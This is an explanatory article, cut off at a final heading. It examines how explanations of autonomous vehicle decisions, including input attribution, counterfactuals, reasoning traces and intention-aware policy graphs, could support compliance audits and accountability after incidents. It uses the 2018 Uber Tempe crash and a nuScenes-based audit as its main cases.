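# Explanations of autonomous vehicle decisions as support for legal compliance checks and accountability after incidents

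## What is an explanation of a driving decision, and what is it wanted for?

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), an automated driving system drives without a person steering or supervising. This corresponds to level 4 (the system drives by itself inside a limited area) or level 5 (it does so anywhere) on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International. At lower levels, a person still has to watch the road or be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

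When a human driver runs a stop sign or hits someone, the police can ask the driver why. An AV has no driver to ask, so regulators, crash investigators and courts look for an explanation in the vehicle's records, its software, or a model that someone builds of its behaviour. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as any information that gives its audience a reason, or part of a reason, for an event in a form they can follow. It can be a sentence, a chart or a coloured image. The definition does not require the reason to be the one that actually produced the decision. Researchers call that property faithfulness.

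### From sensors to steering

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the driving task into four stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors into a picture of the road and the objects on it. Localisation works out where the vehicle is. Planning chooses the route and the next few seconds of movement, and control carries out the plan through steering, throttle and brakes. Planning needs a forecast of what other road users will do, so engineers usually add a prediction step that gives each detected object one or more likely paths.

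In the older, modular design, each stage is a separate program that passes data to other stages in a format engineers chose, such as an object's type, speed and expected path. An investigator can read this data. What happens inside a stage is often much harder to follow, because the stage may be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples. No line of its code defines what a pedestrian looks like, and an engineer can print all the numbers and still not learn why one image was classified as "bicycle" and the next as "other".

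End-to-end designs train the whole chain at once, from sensor data to motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a driving model with up to 7 billion parameters, explains that removing the hand-built interfaces between stages lets engineers optimise everything jointly. But removing them also takes away the places where an investigator would have looked.

Waymo's system falls somewhere between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that pass each other embeddings (lists of numbers that get their meaning only from training) alongside readable items such as objects and road elements. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the vehicle follows it. Waymo justifies this layer on the grounds that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system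 reaches its decisions. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems in similar terms, so Waymo is not the only firm whose learned components are hard to interpret.

### One crash, four explanations

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat, so the car was not an AV in the strict sense, but its automated driving system had control until 0.02 seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled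 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
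| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency; software holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Gradual slowdown and audible alert |

A few programmed rules account for most of this. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded its record of where the object had been. An object labelled "other" had no expected destination, so the software treated it as stationary. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a stationary object, or as traffic in the next lane. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber feared false alarms. By then, the braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent the collision, and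 the software was not designed to use maximum braking only to make a collision less severe.

One possible way to explain the failure to stop is *input attribution*, which identifies the parts of the input that most influenced a given output. It produces a heatmap laid over the camera image or a list of inputs ranked by influence. Applied to the part of Uber's software that labelled objects, it might have shown which lidar returns pushed the label towards "vehicle". It would not have revealed the erased history, because an ordinary rule erased it after the software had assigned the label. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, state more generally that a ranked list does not show how causes lead to effects, however good the ranking. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, also stresses that passengers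 and other lay readers can understand little from heatmaps.

*Causal and counterfactual explanations* describe what produced the outcome and what would or might have happened had something been different. For example, the NTSB said that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A similar explanation for the software would state whether it would have predicted the crossing sooner if it had kept the object's history each time the label changed. Uber modified the software to do this after the crash. Getting more than a plausible guess at the answer requires rerunning the original software, or a good model of it, with only that change.

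An *intent-based*, or teleological, explanation states the goal an action served. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, give the example of braking to let a pedestrian cross. They infer such goals from recorded driving, using a probabilistic model called a policy graph, and need no access to the software. They also argue that because people explain one another's deliberate actions by beliefs, desires and intentions, a goal should mean more to a driver or a legislator than a chart of input weights. The Tempe data show how inferring a goal from behavior could go wrong. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 mph for a right turn on its planned route, but an analyst with only the speed trace and the pedestrian's position could have thought it was starting to yield.

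The last candidate is a *written reasoning trace*, text that the driving model generates before it acts, giving a reason for what it is about to do. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short statement linking something in the scene to a driving decision, and then uses that statement as one input in generating about six seconds of future path. Uber's 2018 software had nothing of the kind. A trace looks like a direct view of the decision because the text comes first. *AutoE2E* (2026), which presents a rival design without any language component, objects that a trace helps only if someone shows that it corresponds to the action taken, and that most researchers assume this without checking. NVIDIA did train Alpamayo-R1 for this correspondence, and reports a 37% improvement in the consistency between reasoning and action.

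### Compliance, accountability and liability

None of these explanations would reproduce the NTSB's conclusion about the crash. The agency said the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by her phone and so failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's choice of crossing place and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The software's decision was only one part of the event, so even a perfect account of it would leave several questions about the people and companies involved unanswered.

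Compliance concerns whether the vehicle met a rule, accountability concerns who must answer for what happened, and liability concerns who must pay or be punished. The literature does not always keep these apart. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues adopt a definition of accountability that includes both the ability to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards and the ability to hold someone responsible when it did not. But a breach can be clear while the maker, the fleet operator and a supplier argue over who must answer for it, and a company sometimes accepts that it must answer for a crash in which its vehicle broke no rule.

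California's current procedure treats the three separately. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an AV commit an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, under the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review for driving that looked dangerous. The DMV investigates and decides what remedy to require. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. The officer's observation is about compliance. Sending the notice to the manufacturer establishes who has to answer for the purposes of the permit. If the vehicle also injured someone, the notice does not determine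 who owes that person compensation.

Atakishiyev and colleagues borrow the terms "responsibility gap" and "liability gap". A responsibility gap arises when nobody can settle whether a human or the automated system was responsible for an accident, and a liability gap arises when it is unclear who must compensate the injured. A better explanation may narrow a responsibility gap by locating the fault, but it does much less for a liability gap, which legislators and courts have to close with rules about who pays.

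### Who asks, and when

An explanation given before an event describes what the vehicle would do. Regulators want to know this before they allow a vehicle on the road, though they ask mainly for demonstrations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted rules in June 2026 that require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The forum's rules also require monitoring and reporting after deployment, and onboard equipment that records safety-relevant data.

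During an event there is time only for a signal, which may go to another part of the software, as with Waymo's path-checking layer, or to a person. In the Tempe crash, the operator got no alert when the software began to hold back braking. Her only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Most methods in this field are post-hoc, meaning they are separate from the system and produce an explanation after it has decided. A policy graph is post-hoc by this definition, but a reasoning trace is not, even if an investigator first reads it a year after the crash.

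An explanation must contain different things depending on when it is used. Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, drew 19 criteria for explanatory evidence from four safety standards and guidance documents. For monitoring on the road, they ask for a signal that is fast enough to compute, detects anomalies and feeds a continuously updated safety indicator. For incident investigation, the evidence must locate the fault, separate root cause from symptom, classify the trigger as known or unknown, and help engineers revise the safety case. They score causal methods no better than written traces for monitoring but clearly better for investigation. The scoring covers only the type of output, so a causal graph with wrong arrows would still get full marks. It also depends, as the team acknowledges, on a strict reading of "causal" in the standards.

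Different audiences also need different explanations. The University of York illustrates this with the Herzberg crash. The driver needed to know something before the car asked for help, a developer needs whatever helps to find the bug, and a regulator needs the observations and road rules on which the car acted. Investigators in particular want a system they can question afterwards. In *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation for this from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which also asks for stored data from before, during and after an accident. They complain that the official paper containing the recommendation gave no further detail about what this would require.

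A court has a narrower job than an investigator. It decides a dispute between parties under set rules of proof, whereas the NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign fault. Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages over the accident it covers. The agency's detailed public explanation of why the Uber car did not stop therefore could not serve as evidence in a damages claim over that crash.

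Montese and colleagues propose intent-based explanations for auditing how a vehicle drives and for assigning accountability after an incident. Auditing is routine work across many journeys. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was investigating whether Waymo's robotaxis still passed stopped school buses after a 2025 recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The regulator can find out whether the cars passed the buses by counting incidents. An explanation becomes useful when it asks why a repair failed, since a car that never recognised the bus needs a different fix from one that recognised it and planned to drive on.

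An inquiry after an incident examines a single event, which at Tempe lasted 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact. A mistaken explanation cannot average out over many similar cases, so Omeiza requires that explanations used by investigators be comprehensive and that someone be able to guarantee they are correct and faithful.

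## How can a vehicle's intentions be inferred from its behaviour?

The case for explaining a vehicle's behaviour by its goals comes from psychology. Montese and colleagues build on the work of Bertram Malle, who studies how people make sense of what others do. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), illustrate his theory with a student called Anne. She studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Both explanations cite the same wish, but only the first gives a reason, something Anne had in mind when she chose to act. In the second, the wish causes her nerves, and she may not notice the connection. People mostly give reasons for behaviour they take to be intentional and causes for behaviour they take to be unintentional.

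When we give a reason explanation for an action, we assume that the action makes sense given what the person wanted and believed, and that the person was aware of the reason. We wouldn't say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she didn't know he had helped. The assumption of awareness is the harder one to apply to a car.

People talk about cars as if they have intentions. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran two online studies using 14 short animated traffic scenes, each showing one blue car from above. In the first, 54 people each watched seven scenes and answered four prompts, which asked them to describe the car's actions, explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, explain how the scene influenced it, and suggest changes to the scene that would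 make it act differently. The researchers told half of them that the car was self-driving and the rest only that it was a car. In the second study, 382 other people gave 5,222 ratings to the 986 answers from the last three prompts.

Even when people were asked only to describe the car, 138 of 361 answers (38%) used the language of purpose, such as waiting "to let" pedestrians cross. Raters slightly preferred both answers to the purpose prompt and answers about what had influenced the car to counterfactual answers (regression coefficients 0.09 and 0.10). Whichever prompt an answer came from, the more a rater thought it mentioned the car's goals, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and no other feature predicted quality as well. But these correlations are between scores from the same person, and someone who likes an explanation may score it generously on every measure. Montese and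 colleagues cite the study as showing that purpose-based explanations satisfy people most, which is a little stronger than the comparison of prompts supports.

Raters' scores showed no detectable difference between explanations by writers who believed a computer was driving and those by writers who believed a person was. The rating questions called the vehicle a self-driving car throughout. These results don't show whether the explanations were true, since the participants were explaining an animation and knew nothing about any software behind it. Gyevnar and colleagues caution that a satisfying explanation may not help anyone predict what the car will do, and that they recruited participants only in the US. They also point out that after an accident, a company could exploit the habit of describing the car as if it were a person to draw attention away from the people who designed it.

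*Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a preprint by researchers in Barcelona, argues for explaining opaque systems in terms of intentions, while accepting that such systems have none because they are not conscious. It describes recognising intent from observation alone as an open problem that may not have a feasible solution. Most earlier methods needed access to the system's plans or to an explicit model of how it decides.

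Seven months later, several of the same researchers published *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that needs neither. The method avoids the open problem by solving an easier one, in which the analyst proposes the goals and uses recorded behaviour to estimate how likely the system is to fulfil each. The researchers tested it on software players in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Montese and colleagues then applied it to driving.

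### Turning a recording into a graph

The driving data comes from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving scenes. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and includes a detailed map and 40 frames, with labels for the surrounding people, vehicles and objects. Montese and colleagues used 830 scenes and treated the recording car as the AV to be explained. The method uses only what the car did and what was around it, so it would run the same way on recordings of a human driver.

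The first step is to replace the raw numbers in each frame with a short description, called a state. Montese and colleagues use eleven features, including the car's speed (stopped, slow, medium or high), its position relative to the lane, what it will do at the next intersection, and whether there is a crosswalk, pedestrian or traffic light ahead. The dataset does not record the driver's or software's commands, so they use thresholds on speed, acceleration and steering to label the action at each step, such as braking, accelerating or turning left.

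These choices determine what the method can find. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy traffic light and a simulated agent that moves forward only on green. If the analyst's description groups yellow with green, nobody can recover that rule from the graph. Yet this description scores better on entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the actions look, than one that keeps green separate. The nuScenes map has no light colours, so the driving graph records only that a traffic light is there.

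More detail also leaves fewer examples of each combination of features. The eleven features allow 122,880 combinations, while 830 scenes of 40 frames each contain about 33,000 frames. Most combinations never occur on a real road, but some that do will appear only a few times in the data. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the critical situations, which most need explaining, are often rare.

The second step is counting. For every state $s$, action $a$ and following state $s'$, the analyst computes

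$$P(s',a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of recorded steps that start in $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those in which the vehicle took action $a$ and ended up in $s'$. The result is the policy graph. Its nodes are states, and its edges are actions with their observed probabilities.

Each probability combines how the vehicle tends to act with how conditions on the road tend to change next. The graph's forecast depends only on the described state, so two cars in the same state get the same forecast. How they reached that state affects the forecast only if the description includes some history.

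### From a goal to an intention value

A desire $d$ consists of a set of states $S_d$ and a set of actions $A_d$ that fulfil the desire in those states. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk, $S_d$ contains every state in which the car is moving with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and $A_d$ contains braking and stopping. Montese and colleagues defined all the desires by hand. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that goals found automatically from statistics may be spurious and that the analyst would still have to work out why anyone should want them.

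The intention value $I_d(s)$ is the probability that a vehicle now in state $s$ will go on to fulfil $d$. It is a sum over all the paths through the graph that lead from $s$ to a state in $S_d$:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,d)}P(p)\,P(A_d\mid \mathrm{last}(p))$$

$$P(p)=\prod_{(s_t,\,a,\,s_{t+1})\in p}P(s_{t+1},a\mid s_t)$$

Here $P(p)$ is the probability of following path $p$, and $\mathrm{last}(p)$ is the state where it ends. The sum excludes paths that already fulfil the desire along the way, because including them would give the expected number of fulfilments, which can exceed 1.

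Paths can loop, so there may be infinitely many of them. The algorithm therefore works backwards. It starts with the probability of the right action in each state of $S_d$, multiplies this by the probability of the step from each preceding state, and passes the result back to that state. It repeats this until the amounts become negligible (usually below 0.0001).

For example, suppose that from its current state a car has a probability of 0.7 of reaching a state with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where it brakes 80% of the time. Otherwise it never reaches such a state, and if it fails to brake it gets no second chance. Then

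$$I_d(s)=0.7\times 0.8=0.56$$

The analyst also chooses a commitment threshold $C$ and attributes the intention to the vehicle wherever $I_d(s)\ge C$. In the same situation, the car in the example counts as intending to let a pedestrian cross if $C=0.5$ but not if $C=0.6$. Once the car reaches the crosswalk, $I_d(s)$ is 0.8, so it has the intention under either threshold.

The 0.7 in this calculation depends partly on how often pedestrians appear. If a car always brakes for pedestrians but has only a 0.4 chance of meeting one on its route, its intention value is 0.4, which is too low to count as an intention under a threshold of 0.5. A worse car that brakes only 60% of the time, on a street where it has a 0.9 chance of meeting a pedestrian, scores 0.54 and passes the threshold. The value before a pedestrian appears is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a car treats pedestrians. The probability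 of braking once a pedestrian is present, which the same graph also provides, is much closer to what an auditor would want.

The formula has no time limit either. If the probabilities are the same, a goal that the car fulfils after a long detour counts as much as one it fulfils immediately.

### How often, and how reliably

Two metrics summarise how well a set of desires fits the recorded behaviour. The *attributed intention probability* is the share of time the vehicle spends in states where the analyst attributes the intention. The *expected intention probability* is the chance that the vehicle then fulfils it. With $P(s)$ as the share of recorded time in state $s$,

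$$\text{attributed}=\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)$$

$$\text{expected}=\frac{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)\,I_d(s)}{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C}P(s)}$$

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat the first as a measure of interpretability, because it shows how much of the behaviour gets an explanation, and the second as a measure of reliability.

A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable, but the analyst attributes them less often. Suppose the car in the example spends 10% of its time in the first state, with a value of 0.56, and 7% at the crosswalk, with a value of 0.8, and that all its other states have values below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the analyst attributes the intention 17% of the time, and the car then fulfils it with a probability of about 66%. A threshold of 0.6 excludes the first state, so the analyst attributes the intention only 7% of the time, but the probability rises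 to 80%. Adding desires increases the share of time with some intention. With enough desires and a low enough threshold, an analyst could probably find an intention for every moment of a drive, but would often be wrong.

For the nuScenes car, with a threshold of 0.5, Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and the probability that the car would fulfil it averaged 92.0%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the attributed time comes from lane keeping. Almost any ordinary driving fulfils that intention, since the car only has to go straight, accelerate or brake while moving forward in its lane with no turn coming up. The 92.0% also could not have been below 50%, because it is an average of values that are all at least 0.5. And since the intention values come from the same graph as everything else, the figure measures how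 consistently the car behaved in the recordings and does not test the explanation against new driving or against the software.

The Overcooked experiments included a control player that picked its actions at random. It also scored high on expected intention probability, the reliability metric, because in a few states random moves were likely to fulfil one of the desires eventually. Its score on the other metric was low, since it was in such states less than 0.1% of the time. A high reliability score alone is therefore not evidence that a player was pursuing a goal.

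Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest plotting the intention values over time to find stretches with no intention, or with a strong one that is never fulfilled. In one game, a player had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, the player needed a plate to serve it, and its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of passing a plate. The analyst can respond to a gap like this by adding a desire, changing the description, or concluding that the behaviour really is aimless.

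### Scene 1084

Montese and colleagues use one nuScenes scene to show how the method explains particular moments. The car joins a main road and moves left towards a middle lane. When it has almost changed lanes, another car cuts in from the far-left lane without signalling, and the first car brakes almost to a stop. The other driver hesitates, and the first car finishes changing lanes and drives on.

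The method can answer three kinds of question about such a scene:

- *What does the vehicle intend to do?* The answer lists every desire whose intention value is at or above the threshold.
- *How does it plan to do it?* The algorithm moves through the graph from the current state, choosing at each step the next state with the highest intention value, until the vehicle can fulfil the desire.
- *Why would it take this action?* The algorithm computes the average change in intention value that follows the action:

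$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,I_d(s')-I_d(s)$$

If the change is positive, the action furthers the intention. If not, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the algorithm also reports the probability of an increase and its likely size. When neither figure is good enough for any desire, the action counts as unintentional, at least for the desires the analyst listed.

Montese and colleagues asked these questions at two frames, about three seconds apart.

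| Question | Frame 14, at high speed | Frame 20, nearly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| What does it intend? | Keep its lane (0.993) | Change lane to the right (0.589) |
| How would it do that? | Brake, accelerate or go straight | Accelerate while turning right |
| How would it keep its lane? | The same single step | Six steps, mostly accelerating and turning right |
| Why would it brake? | | To change lane to the left, with a 0.200 probability of a 0.008 increase |
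| Why would it accelerate while turning right? | | To change lane to the right, with a 0.200 probability of a 0.411 increase |

The car braked at frame 20, visibly to avoid the car cutting in. An investigator would want this action explained more than any other in the scene, but the method could not give this reason because avoiding a collision was not on the list of desires. Instead, it offered a change to the left lane as the explanation, with an increase too small to explain anything. Under the original rule, which considers only intentions above the threshold, the braking would probably have counted as unintentional. Montese and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding desires for obstacle avoidance and emergency braking. That would probably fix the explanation for this scene, but they knew what to add because they had already watched it.

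To produce a "how" answer, the algorithm picks the most favourable route through situations that occurred somewhere in the data, including what other road users did. It does not recover a plan that the car's software made. For example, in the fourth of the six steps for getting back to lane keeping, the description changes from having an object ahead to having none, which the car cannot make happen by itself. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also offer a version that samples many possible routes and reports which ones fail.

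The last row of the table shows what followed when the car accelerated to the right in states with the same description, not what would have happened if it had done so this time. The probability is a round 0.200, so it may be based on very few cases. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that policy graphs cannot provide true counterfactuals, because these require a causal model and not only observed frequencies.

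Another anomaly in the scene is that the car begins moving left soon after it joins the main road, but the computed intention to change lane appears noticeably later. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the nuScenes map, which lacks part of a lane divider that exists on the real road. Because the lane-position feature depends on the map, the early frames got the wrong descriptions and therefore the wrong intention values. They count this as a success because the method exposed an error in the dataset, but it did so only because they could compare the plot with video. Without the video, the car would have seemed to decide late.

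At frame 20, several goals plausibly compete, and the method scores each separately without showing which takes priority. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) presents a first step towards extracting such priorities from observed behaviour.

### What "intention" means here

Other researchers use "intention" to mean something inside the system. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) defines an intention as a part of an agent's mental state that drives its behaviour. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with software that engineers build around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its method explains an action by looking up the goals above that action in the program's goal tree, so the goal it reports is part of the program.

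An intention value summarises how often the vehicle went on to do a certain thing from situations like this one, under goals and descriptions the analyst chose. It does not correspond to anything in the vehicle. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe the aim in similarly modest terms, as explaining actions by the situations they bring about. The method keeps a little of Malle's assumption of rationality, because it connects actions to outcomes they make more likely, but it drops the assumption of awareness entirely. The nuScenes descriptions come from the dataset's labels and map, so they record that a pedestrian was ahead whether or not the car's own software had recognised one.

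For the Uber crash in Tempe, a policy graph built from accurate labels would have shown a pedestrian in front of the car and the car driving on without braking. If the list of desires had included a suitable one, an analyst could have attributed to the car an intention to ignore her, even though its software had never recognised her as a pedestrian. Building the states from the software's own labels would bring the result closer to a reason in Malle's sense. However, that requires access to internal records, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't need such access.

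The same caution applies to the "unsafe desires" that Montese and colleagues register alongside the safe ones. One of these is to accelerate when the car is already driving fast towards a cyclist or motorcyclist. A high value for this desire means that the car is likely to end up doing this, which a regulator would want to know. However, the value does not depend on whether the software had detected the rider.

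## Can inferred intentions show whether a vehicle obeys traffic law?

Montese and colleagues use intention values to audit legal compliance. They write lawful and unlawful conduct as desires, compute how often the recorded car had each intention and how reliably it followed through, and then look for reasons behind the exceptions. They think this method could be used to "assess" whether a vehicle stays within acceptable legal boundaries. The companion paper *Intention-aware policy graphs for explainable autonomous driving* (Montese, Giménez Ábalos and colleagues, 2025) uses the stronger word "verify".

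### Writing traffic rules as desires

The table lists the desires that matter most for compliance, using a commitment threshold of 0.5. The last two columns show the attributed and expected intention probabilities.

| Desire | Situation | Actions that fulfil it | Attributed | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach a stop sign | Moving near a stop sign, no relevant traffic light | Braking or stopping | 2.6% (by day) | 83.6% |
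| Ignore a stop sign | The same | Anything else | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | Moving near a crosswalk, pedestrian ahead | Braking or stopping | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore pedestrians at speed | Medium or high speed, pedestrian ahead | Anything without braking | Rarely | 85.5% |
| Ignore pedestrians when slow | Low speed, pedestrian ahead | Accelerating | Rarely | 78.9% |
| Approach a traffic light | Moving near a relevant light | Braking or stopping | Rarely | 83.6% |
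| Any safe desire | | | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | | | 6.2% | 85.9% |

Three of these desires have the same figure, 83.6%. This may be a coincidence, but only the stop-sign figure reappears in the separate results for daytime driving, so the other two could be copying errors.

The policy graph does not contain the traffic code, which enters only through the analyst's definitions. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) lists norms among the components that the method still lacks. The graph has no speed limits, so it cannot be used to detect speeding, and no desire covers running a red light. The same list of desires is used for Boston and Singapore, which have different traffic codes and drive on opposite sides of the road. *DualCross* (2023), a study of how well perception software transfers between cities, reports that 467 of the annotated scenes come from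 Boston and 383 from Singapore.

The 75.4% safe share in the last two rows includes almost every moment that the audit also marks as unsafe, so it is not a compliance rate. The safe and unsafe shares add up to 81.6%, but Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention, safe or unsafe, only 75.7% of the time. The two must therefore overlap about 5.9% of the time, which is nearly all of the unsafe share of about 6%. They can overlap because a car can, for example, keep its lane while driving past a stop sign.

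### Who was driving?

Montese and colleagues describe nuScenes as recordings from an AV, but expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously", according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that shares two authors with the original paper. The original, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), easily gives the impression that the car drove itself, because it calls the car an AV approved for public roads and never states outright who drove it. Even the abstract of *nuScenes Revisited* refers to a fully autonomous vehicle, presumably because the cars came from a robotaxi pilot in Singapore.

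The audit measured people driving a car fitted with an AV's sensors, so it contains no evidence about whether any AV obeys traffic law. It still demonstrates the method, but a regulator cannot cite the 3.2% or the 6.2% as evidence for or against automated driving.

The figures are also a poor guide to how people normally drive. Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 nuScenes scenes by hand from about 15 hours of recordings, looking for busy intersections, construction sites, rare objects, jaywalkers, incorrect behaviour and situations that might be difficult for an AV. An auditor measuring how often a fleet breaks a rule needs either every journey or a random sample of them.

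### What counts as obeying a stop sign

By day, these expert drivers had the intention to ignore a stop sign 3.6% of the time and the intention to approach one properly only 2.6% of the time. The definitions of these intentions can explain the figures without assuming that the drivers habitually broke the law.

Both desires apply whenever the car is moving near a stop sign, and the frames are half a second apart, so a correct stop can raise both scores. Suppose a driver approaches the sign at constant speed for one frame, brakes to a halt, waits, and pulls away. The frame before the braking fulfils the unlawful desire, and the braking fulfils the lawful one. Pulling away probably fulfils the unlawful desire again if the sign's stop area is still in front of the car.

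A rolling stop can pass as lawful. The definition used by Montese and colleagues accepts braking as an alternative to stopping, so a driver who slows to walking pace and rolls over the line has fulfilled the desire. They nevertheless suggest that rolling stops account for the 16.4% of cases in which the car does not fulfil its intention to approach a sign. The analyst could easily fix the definition by requiring a standstill near the sign, because the graph already records whether the car has stopped.

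The 3.2% is a share of time, nearly nine minutes of the about 4.6 hours that the 830 scenes last, so it also doesn't show how many stop signs the car ran. A compliance rate would need the number of stop signs the car reached and the number at which it failed to stop.

The results for night driving show no intention to approach a stop sign and none to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a weakness in the vehicle's vision, errors in the sign labels, or night routes through areas without stop signs. The vehicle's vision is very unlikely to be the cause, because a person was driving and the sign information comes from a map that is the same day and night.

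By definition, any action near a stop sign fulfils one of the two desires, so in every such situation at least one has a probability of 0.5 or more, and the analyst has to attribute that desire. If neither desire ever appears, the car never moved near a stop sign at night according to the map, except perhaps where there was also a traffic light.

The way the team collected the data makes this plausible. *DualCross* counts only 99 night scenes among the 850 annotated ones, or about 33 minutes of driving. At the daytime rate, the intention to approach a stop sign would appear for less than a minute of that time. *PreSight* (2024), another study of perception software, gives a breakdown in which at least 66 of the 99 night scenes come from two Singapore districts, One North and Holland Village, which supply less than a third of nuScenes as a whole. Most likely the drivers met no stop signs after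 dark, though a map that omitted the signs on those roads would produce the same zeros. Either way, the audit found a gap in the dataset, which is not evidence of how anyone drove.

### Pedestrians and traffic lights

The car had the intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk 1.0% of the time, and the probability that it would fulfil this intention was 83.6%. Montese and colleagues interpret the remaining 16.4% as cases where the driver does not slow down or stop. They consider it unlikely that the car ran anyone over, and suggest that the driver may have steered around people, disregarded pedestrians outside the car's lane, or passed construction workers and police officers directing traffic. The graph treats all of these people as pedestrians on the road ahead. However, it is lawful to drive on when a police officer waves you through, and often lawful to pass someone standing well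 clear of your lane.

Some of the 16.4% may involve no failure to brake. If the pedestrian turns back before the car gets close, the intention remains unfulfilled and nobody has done anything wrong. The intention also remains unfulfilled if the recording stops before then, and Montese and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes end in the middle of a manoeuvre. An unfulfilled intention can thus be a violation, a lawful manoeuvre, a missed opportunity or a gap in the labels, and an auditor cannot tell which from the number alone.

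The problem is more basic for traffic lights, because the map didn't include light colours and Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. They attribute most of the unfulfilled cases to green lights and a few, possibly, to violations. The fulfilled cases are no more informative, because a driver who brakes for a slower car at a green light is counted the same as one who stops at a red. This part of the audit therefore can't show whether people obey traffic lights, only how often they slow down near them.

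At least some of the missing data exists. Fong and colleagues describe OpenLane-V2, a later dataset that builds on nuScenes, adds traffic lights with their current status, and links them to the lanes they control. With that information, an analyst could distinguish red lights from green ones and add a desire for running a red light.

### Averages and single offences

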